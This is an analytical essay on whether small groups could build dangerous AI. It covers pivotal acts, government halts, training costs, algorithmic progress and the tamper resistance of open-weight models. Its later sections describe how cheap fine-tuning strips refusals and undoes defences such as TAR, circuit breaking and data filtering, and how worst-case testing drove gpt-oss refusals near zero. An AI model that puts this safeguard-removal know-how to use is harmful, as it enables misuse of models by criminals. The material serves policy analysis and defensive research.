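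### How much time it would buy

A pivotal act is meant to give humanity time, but it might not give much. Governments would regard a company that had destroyed their computers as an enemy. They could arrest its staff, seize its AI and rebuild the chip factories. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether a government would back the team, he said he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into that position, even if they had solved alignment.

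To keep the world from recovering, the company would have to hold off governments for as long as the danger lasted. Christiano points out that anyone with enough power to do this could also dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see the company as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. This seems the most serious practical objection to a pivotal act, because it applies even if the AI works perfectly and its owners mean well.

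The winning project might also face pressure from inside. Thomas Cederborg argues in a 2024 post, listed in the forum index *Pivotal acts*, that shutting down every competitor might not buy much time. The people in charge might still have to decide quickly what goals to give a more powerful successor AI, and could choose badly. Wentworth objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader pointed out that, by the usual definition, a pivotal act only has to improve humanity's chances drastically. Nobody can be sure beforehand that an act will meet either definition.

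A commenter in *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, which are rarely how anyone makes a complex system safer. Yudkowsky would keep it because people can describe almost any work as relevant to AI safety, and a strict term makes them explain how their work would end the danger.

### Do the premises hold for small groups?

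Yudkowsky's premises require only that building a dangerous AI eventually becomes cheap enough for a small group. They don't require fine-tuning to be dangerous, since a student who removes a downloaded model's safeguards has not made a superintelligence. Repeating the training of Kimi K2.5 on 16 H100s would take 29 years today. If the computation needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a group with those chips could match the model with a one-year run starting in about three years. But a superintelligence might take far more computation than Kimi K2.5, and the trend may slow before a small group could train one.

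Open weights could make the danger arrive sooner. If a company released a model that was just short of dangerous, a small group might make it dangerous through post-training, without waiting for pretraining to become cheap. The argument would then be about fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and a pivotal act after the release might come too late.

The premise that restraint only delays the danger is probably true, but the delay could be long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are for companies and countries with large computers. Small groups would slow down too, because they would get no new base models and fewer new methods. Yudkowsky's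 open-source collaborative might need much longer than a year.

It may also be unnecessary to stop everyone from building dangerous AI. A commenter on an essay by the AI risk campaigner Otto Barten argued that people with aligned AI could defend themselves against a later misaligned AI because they would have far more resources. They could find software weaknesses before an attacker did, and use barriers, detectors and sterilisation against biological weapons. A small group would be the weakest of the attackers they faced. Barten answered that the public would be frightened of letting even an aligned AI become so powerful. He also expects attack to remain easier than defence. If he is wrong about that, a pivotal act is unnecessary.

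Destroying chips would also have a limited effect on models that already exist. The weights would survive on ordinary disks, and a small model can run on a computer's main processor without a GPU. Such a processor can read roughly 50 gigabytes a second from memory, and it has to read the whole model to produce each token. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, so it would produce about 12 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

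Training would slow down much more. At a trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for a good desktop processor, the fine-tune that takes 20 minutes on an H100 would take five or six days, and pretraining the same model would take about 23,000 years. Burning all GPUs would therefore prevent a small group from building a much stronger model, which is what Yudkowsky cares about most, but it would do little to stop a criminal whose existing model was already dangerous enough.

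### From one company's act to a halt by governments

MIRI has since put its hopes in governments. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down large computing clusters, track every GPU sold and limit the computation used for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. They would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. Yudkowsky still supported using force against anyone who carried on, but by governments acting under an agreement rather than by a company acting alone.

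MIRI (2024) says that until recently it had much more hope in aligned AI somehow stopping other people from building AGI than in a worldwide agreement, which looked very difficult. It changed strategy because it lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public and politicians took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. MIRI still thought success very unlikely, but more likely than with any other plan it knew. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later. By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), public communication and policy had become its top priority.

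A halt by governments avoids the central difficulty of a pivotal act, because nobody has to build a dangerously powerful AI to carry it out. It is also consistent with "AGI Ruin" (2022), where Yudkowsky allowed that restraint could do more than delay the danger if progress in chips and algorithms stopped everywhere, though he didn't expect that to happen. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop this progress by restricting research as well as training.

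Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, argues that governments would need to restrict AI development even if somebody solved alignment. Leading companies apparently do not plan a pivotal act, so after one of them built a safe superintelligence, others could still build an unsafe one, and only regulation would stop them. But regulation that could keep everyone else from building advanced AI could also apply to the leading companies. If governments could enforce it for as long as necessary, it would prevent extinction even if nobody solved alignment. Barten adds that a pivotal act would also have to be sustained, since the AI would have to keep destroying any new hardware that could run a rival.

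The reasoning seems right if lasting enforcement is possible, but enforcement is the hardest part. One commenter feared that a government able to prevent AGI permanently would have to be more stable than any in history, and could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Barten replied that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and that only some industries and researchers would lose some freedoms. That reply is more believable for rules about data centres than for those about home computers. Another commenter noted that any rule strong enough to stop people from training a model across many consumer devices would seem quite authoritarian.

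Barten's readers also disagreed about what a pivotal act is. One called it an attempt to turn a political problem into a technical one, since a minority would be forcing the majority to stop building AGI. Defenders answered that the purpose is to give an AI one specific task, so its makers don't have to trust it to decide what is best for the world. Both descriptions can be true. An AI with a narrow task may be easier to align, but the people whose computers it destroys still haven't agreed to that.

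Some recent proposals resemble Critch's pivotal process more than a complete halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors recommended a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence under an international deal. Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check what they are doing. Small groups would get no new weights from these companies, but they could learn the companies' best training methods if the disclosures were public. MIRI would keep many of those methods unpublished.

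## How far a small group can get on modest hardware

A small group can alter an open model, but people disagree about how much that matters. If the result is always a poor copy of what the leading companies already have, governments can concentrate on those companies. But if cheap hardware keeps catching up, more and more people will be able to build something dangerous, as Yudkowsky predicts, and governments will have to keep lowering any limit on computation.

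### What each budget buys

The table uses the same 8-billion-parameter model and token counts as before. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, $100,000 buys 40,000 hours, or about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Activity | One gaming card | Server with eight H100s | $100,000 of rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | One user, faster than reading speed | Many users at once | One chip for four and a half years |
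| Fine-tuning | 2 hours | 2.5 minutes | 120,000 runs |
| Heavy post-training | 12 weeks | 42 hours | 120 runs |
| Pretraining | 350 years | 7 years | 8% of one run |

A group with $100,000 could put this model through heavy post-training 120 times, but could pay for only 8% of the pretraining that produced it. MIRI's more favourable assumptions about chips and prices would raise that share to about 14%.

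Larger models run into memory limits first. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone would take at least 16 cards. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, enough to run the model. The 2.78-trillion-parameter model released this year needs about 1,390 gigabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold.

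Training takes much more memory than running a model. Standard fine-tuning of every weight needs roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes for the trillion-parameter model, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this, but training still needs memory for intermediate results.

A patient user can also keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory. If the trillion-parameter model uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, the processor must read 16 gigabytes per token. Reading 50 gigabytes a second, it would produce about three tokens a second. That is tolerable for a single question but far too slow for reinforcement learning, which requires a huge number of attempts.

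### What post-training adds

Fine-tuning can improve a model a good deal for very little money. In January 2025, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1-32B, which they made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with worked solutions written by a Google model. The final run took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, which would cost about $17 at the price assumed above. In scores collected by Epoch AI, s1-32B answered 59.6% of 198 graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, a gain of about 25 questions. A second version, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.6%, but the further gain of about eight questions could be luck.

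Training one model on another's outputs like this is called distillation. The $17 leaves out the researchers' time, their earlier experiments, and the far larger cost of both the model they started from and the one that wrote the solutions.

Reinforcement learning costs more, but a hobby club could still afford a small run. In February 2025, a team at Berkeley spent about $4,500 training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, which raised its score on an American school competition from 29% to 43%.

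Neither result shows that the models learned much that was new. A thousand worked solutions contain very little graduate science, so s1-32B probably improved mainly by learning to reason at length with knowledge it already had. Researchers can check for a new capability by letting the original model try each problem hundreds of times. If it sometimes succeeds, the training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. The case for a new capability is much stronger when only the trained model can solve the problem.

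Greater reliability can still turn a useless model into a dangerous one. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it has a 60% chance of getting each step right, it completes the task about once in 165 attempts, but at 90% it does so about once in three.

The large companies have gained far more from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. A downloaded model may therefore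 have a lot of room for improvement, though OpenAI had far more computers, data and staff than a small group would have.

These gains also tend to be concentrated in the tasks the developer trained for. Epoch AI found that progress sped up as companies did more reinforcement learning, but it saw no acceleration on an index based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on that kind of problem. A narrow improvement may be enough for a small group with one particular aim.

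How far a small group can get also depends on its choice of method. In one comparison cited by Epoch AI, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved with added computation more than twice as fast as a common alternative did. Anyone can use such a method once its inventors publish it.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

Researchers call it algorithmic progress when better methods or data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. At that rate, MIRI's 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within three years to hold developers to the same level of performance.

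Other estimates range from much slower to much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of three- to fourfold a year, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold from comparisons with Meta's Llama models, but some of its ranges run from no progress to tenfold. MIRI's analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), uses the most efficient model at each level of capability and gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averages the levels. Its forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

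Patel and Han (2026) are one of two groups that measured progress by experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

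Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, an older design, to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that all the improvements they studied together cut the computation needed for large runs by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs, the saving may have been only 20-fold in ten years.

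| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Time for 16 chips to become one |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | 1.35-fold | 9 years |
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9-fold | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2.1-fold | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 8-fold | 16 months to 2 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16- to 60-fold | 8 to 12 months |

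The nine-year figure is probably too slow for these groups, because it applies to runs of about 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 finishes in 25 seconds.

Unlike the others, the fastest estimates include post-training and distillation, so they count gains that a new small model made by learning from a larger one. They may also reflect developers tuning their models to popular tests. The rates for separate capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the average isn't very informative.

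*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of how distillation affects these figures. It covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and finds that the computation major developers needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold. The comparison ends with an efficient model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which the paper lists at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left on 94 billion tokens. That training alone accounts for the 10^21.4 FLOP, so the figure seems to leave out the larger model's pretraining.

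A small group can also learn from a larger model, as long as somebody publishes it. The faster rates are therefore a reasonable guide for groups that can learn from new open models, and roughly two- to fourfold a year is a reasonable guide for groups that have to train from scratch. Stopping releases would keep people from getting the newest weights and also slow down their efforts to catch up.

### Who can do the research

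Small groups can also improve training methods. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP each, which takes one H100 about seven hours. At that size, $100,000 would pay for roughly 5,700 such runs. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers have cut the time to train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100s from 45 minutes to under three. The contest helped establish a training method called Muon, and Moonshot later used a version of it for its Kimi models.

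AI agents may make this research much cheaper. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. Agents have already contributed to some speedrun records, but these are poor evidence of how much agents can do alone, because their failures go unrecorded and some of the ideas may have come from their training data. The open model GLM-5.3 can do some long technical jobs without help. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

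Discoveries at this scale may not carry over to larger models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the best improvements look unimpressive in small tests, so a group with a single server might discard them.

### OpenAI's secret methods

Most of this evidence predates February 2026, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster. OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses in November (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a line to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

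This does not mean that the computation needed for a given capability is falling seven times faster, since loss also falls when a company uses more computation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have applied two years of accumulated research at once, on much larger computers. METR noted on 5 December that two capability indices show no matching break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

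If OpenAI did find much better methods, it has not disclosed them. A published loss curve shows competitors what result is possible but not how to achieve it. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than small developers to reach the same score, and infer that methods may spread more slowly than people assume.

Small groups can benefit from a secret method without learning it if another company matches the result and publishes the weights. Companies have continued to do this. In October 2025, the best open models were about three months behind the best public closed ones. The gap was about the same this December, on a different index, after the break in OpenAI's data. Unless OpenAI is keeping its best models private, either the break brought less new capability than the losses suggest, or open developers found similar improvements themselves.

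### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue on theoretical grounds that small developers will eventually catch up even if the leaders keep spending more, because the returns to computation diminish. In the formula they use, a model trained with *C* FLOP has a loss of 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155. No model can get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computation removes only about 30% of the loss above that floor, so each extra dollar the leader spends reduces the loss by less.

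One comparison starts with two developers who each spend $1,000 on training in 2017, when that was enough for a leading model. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader's budget grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. After *t* years, the small developer's effective computation has grown by a factor of 3.9^*t* and the leader's by 14^*t*.

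Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following losses above the floor.

| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. The spending in the last row is impossible, because $110 trillion is about a year of the world's economic output, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes little if spending growth stops after five years. The timing of the peak is more sensitive to the assumptions, and an older version of the scaling formula puts it about ten years after the start instead of three.

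The prediction also depends heavily on both developers benefiting equally from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the same lead author, undermines that assumption. If the small developer's methods improve only 1.35-fold a year, the rate for very small runs, while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the gap peaks at 0.41, twice its peak under the original assumption. After ten years it is still 0.30. The small developer catches up eventually, but perhaps too late to matter. Keeping the best methods secret would have a similar effect.

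A small gap in loss may also hide a large gap in capability. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, which affects so few words in ordinary text that mastering it barely improves a model's average loss. In a contest such as an attack on a defended computer system, a slight advantage may decide who wins. The formula from Gundlach and colleagues covers models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to models trained on their own output. That is a serious limitation now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning at all.

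Real data support part of the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. For training, they could estimate computation only roughly, from model size, and the results were inconclusive. The gap may have been constant or growing. The evidence that cheap models catch up is therefore much stronger for using models than for training them.

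### Catching a target or catching the leader

Better methods help the leaders too. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year for everyone, and the leaders also buy more chips, a small group with fixed hardware falls further behind them in computation. The leaders are buying more chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models in their data to computation, though they left out reasoning models and relied on rough estimates for some closed ones.

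Besides doing one big training run, leading companies can use their computation to test thousands of ideas at a realistic scale, generate training data with existing models, and run the attempts that reinforcement learning requires. A group with eight chips has to choose among these. It seems very unlikely to overtake a leading company unless it discovers a quite different approach to AI.

A small group can be dangerous without overtaking the leading developers. As computing requirements fall, every fixed level of capability eventually comes within its reach, including the level needed to help a novice make a biological weapon. A wide lead helps if the leaders use it to build defences. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only large developers have a capability a "governance window", and they doubt that limits on total computation can keep the capability scarce afterwards.

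When Epoch AI last measured the lag for consumer hardware, in August 2025, it found that a model running on one top gaming card, then priced under $2,500, could match the best models of six to twelve months before. For example, OpenAI's o1 answered 75% of a set of graduate science questions correctly in December 2024, and seven months later a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG answered 74%. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The lag also may not be the same today, since Mozilla more recently found that the best single-chip model was 23 points below the leader.

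A gaming card can run these models but could not have trained them. Developers now train open models on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the most efficient ratio for training, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, because the extra training improves a small model without making it harder to run. That is roughly 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training a 32-billion-parameter model would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $4.3 million at the rental price assumed above.

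A small group gets all of this free when a company publishes the weights. If companies stopped publishing them, the group would have to wait until it could afford to do the training itself. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, the $4.3 million cost would fall to $100,000 in about two and a half years. The wait would be longer if small training runs benefit less from new methods, or if researchers stopped publishing those methods.

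## Whether released weights can be made hard to misuse

If developers could publish models that stayed useful for ordinary work but resisted retraining for harm, governments would have much less reason to restrict releases, hosting or private fine-tuning. Researchers call this property tamper resistance. They have made progress since 2024, but none of the methods described below would reliably stop a determined group with a rented server.

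### Why refusals are weak protection

A company that runs a model on its own computers backs up refusal training with separate programs that check questions and answers, and it watches accounts for signs of misuse. Someone who downloads the weights faces only the refusals, because they can run the model without the other safeguards.

Refusal training also changes very little in the model. It uses relatively little data and mostly makes "I can't help with that" the most likely reply to certain requests, without removing the knowledge gained in pretraining. A short fine-tune is enough to reverse it because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

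In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters would still refuse dangerous requests after each of nine alterations. They scored answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing reply. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that loses most of its knowledge is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst alteration, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't help in a preliminary test, where a model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

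Two of the nine alterations imitated innocent customisation, and these also weakened the refusals, though much less than the other seven did. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may therefore damage the safeguards without noticing.

Most people who misuse an open model don't need to remove its safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. A safeguard that stops 99% of the people who attack it may therefore not prevent misuse for long.

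### Training safeguards to survive fine-tuning

Developers can try to make the safeguards themselves harder to remove. One way is to rehearse the attack during training:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it to answer dangerous questions.
2. The training program measures how well the copy learned to do so.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well next time, while keeping the model good at ordinary tasks.
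4. It repeats this with many simulated attacks.

TAR, an early tamper-resistance method, works roughly this way. Another method, circuit breaking, targets the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. It trains the model to keep these numbers the same for harmless text but make them very different for dangerous text, so that the later layers can't use them.

Inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. The defences do much worse when other researchers attack them, with the best lasting only several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A step adjusts the weights once, after one batch of text. For a model with 7 billion parameters and batches of about 33,000 tokens, 300 steps would take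 a single H100 about 17 minutes.

In Hossain and colleagues' retest, TAR partly protected one 8-billion-parameter model, lowering its worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also made the model less accurate. Before any attack, the protected model scored only 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

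Some of the defences did work against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. One cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that wants to customise a model without weakening its refusals, but an attacker can choose a stronger attack. The developer also has to guess in advance which kinds of retraining to prepare for. An attacker can then try dozens of settings on the finished model and needs only one that works.

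### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning about dangerous subjects by removing material on them from the pretraining data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, which should take much longer than removing its refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. To build the filter, they had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology. The stronger version of the filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, 8% to 9% of the total. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the suspect documents during the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took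 less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They had to discard many, because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest of the four answers. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filter did not measurably reduce their abilities in other subjects.

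Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology documents left out of their training, for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

Training on 305 million tokens takes very little compute. The usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in an hour. The real runs were less efficient and took 17 hours on two H200s, which are about as fast as H100s. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, that would cost $85. The experiment stopped at 305 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much training would restore the knowledge completely, but O'Brien and colleagues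 acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

They think the training data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Their harmless stand-in data, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Making dangerous data would require expert help and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. This is a plausible barrier for a group without a biologist, but nobody knows how good the data would have to be. If one group published its retrained model, other groups wouldn't need the data.

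### The retest of "Deep Ignorance"

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) retested two of these models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that much of the filter's advantage could disappear. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left all its answers the same, then trained it on questions from the biology test. After 293 steps, it answered 69.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge.

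These runs were about a thirtieth as long as O'Brien and colleagues' longest ones. The researchers repeated each run only three times, and the results often varied by about five percentage points. On questions that the models had not trained on, the changed filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so the filter may still have had some effect. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can be useful but object to treating it as a guarantee. They seem to be right, since a defence that looks strong against one form of training may be weak against another.

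They also give a mathematical reason why removing a model's information about a subject can't guarantee that it will relearn the subject slowly. Suppose *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always *x*, and a very simple model gives the answer *ax*. If *a* is 0, the model always answers 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. Its error is (*a* − 1)² / 2, which has a slope of −1 when *a* is 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. A real language model is far more complicated, but it too may contain no information about a subject and still be able to learn it quickly.

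### Stronger versions of filtering

Several groups have tried to improve on plain filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested concentrating unwanted knowledge in particular weights, which the developer can then delete. Undoing this took as many steps as undoing strict filtering.

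In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For a model with about a billion parameters, suppression raised this number from 0.10 million with filtering alone to 2.09 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest.

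A 20-fold improvement adds only about half a minute to the attacker's work. The table converts the published results into time on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

| Safeguard | Parameters | Hostile fine-tuning | Result | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model | 2 seconds |
| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model | 33 seconds |
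| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Resisted throughout | 9 hours |

Filtering looks thousands of times stronger in the last row than in the first, probably in large part because the researchers measured different things. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes it better at predicting them, but it takes longer to learn the facts needed to answer a hard question. Any claim that a model "resists" a certain number of tokens therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

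Larger models may also be easier to retrain, relative to their size. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, undoing a filter took less computation as a share of what pretraining had used. This matters because the models that worry governments are hundreds of times larger than the ones they tested.

At most, any such safeguard can force an attacker to repeat the pretraining. That would take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or $40,000 of rented H100s, for O'Brien and colleagues' models, and would cost about $10 million for Kimi K2.5. Perfect tamper resistance would therefore be a serious barrier in a large model and a modest one in a small model, and the barrier would shrink as training became cheaper. Current methods are far from this limit, since the $85 attack used only about 1/1,800 of the pretraining computation.

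### What filtering can't remove

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when they could read the summary. Anyone can therefore supply the missing knowledge by connecting a filtered model to a search engine or giving it a textbook. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the weights. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

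How much this matters depends on what the user can find. If the dangerous information is easy to look up, the user could read it without a model. If it is scattered across hundreds of technical papers, the user needs help finding and understanding the right ones. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. A filtered model might therefore be a poor research assistant even with access to the papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

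Filtering pretraining data also seems to prevent misuse only when the misuse depends on specialist knowledge. Models pretrained without abusive text can still learn to produce it, because insults require no such knowledge. Filtering therefore does little to prevent harassment, fraud or propaganda, for which a small group mostly needs a model that complies with its requests.

Hacking is harder to classify because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering out that knowledge would have made GLM-5.2 useless to Hugging Face's staff when they analysed the July break-in. The problem is milder in biology, where removing medical knowledge made the models in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments somewhat worse at the rest of biology too.

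Mildly filtering a model's pretraining data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data when it pretrained its two gpt-oss models. The larger one still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can't yet prevent harmful retraining, but they can find out what it would produce. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI before it released gpt-oss. They acted as an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could do a lot of post-training but could not pretrain a comparable model. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, they reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities.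 They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The altered model was slightly weaker overall than o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reached the same conclusion about the altered model.

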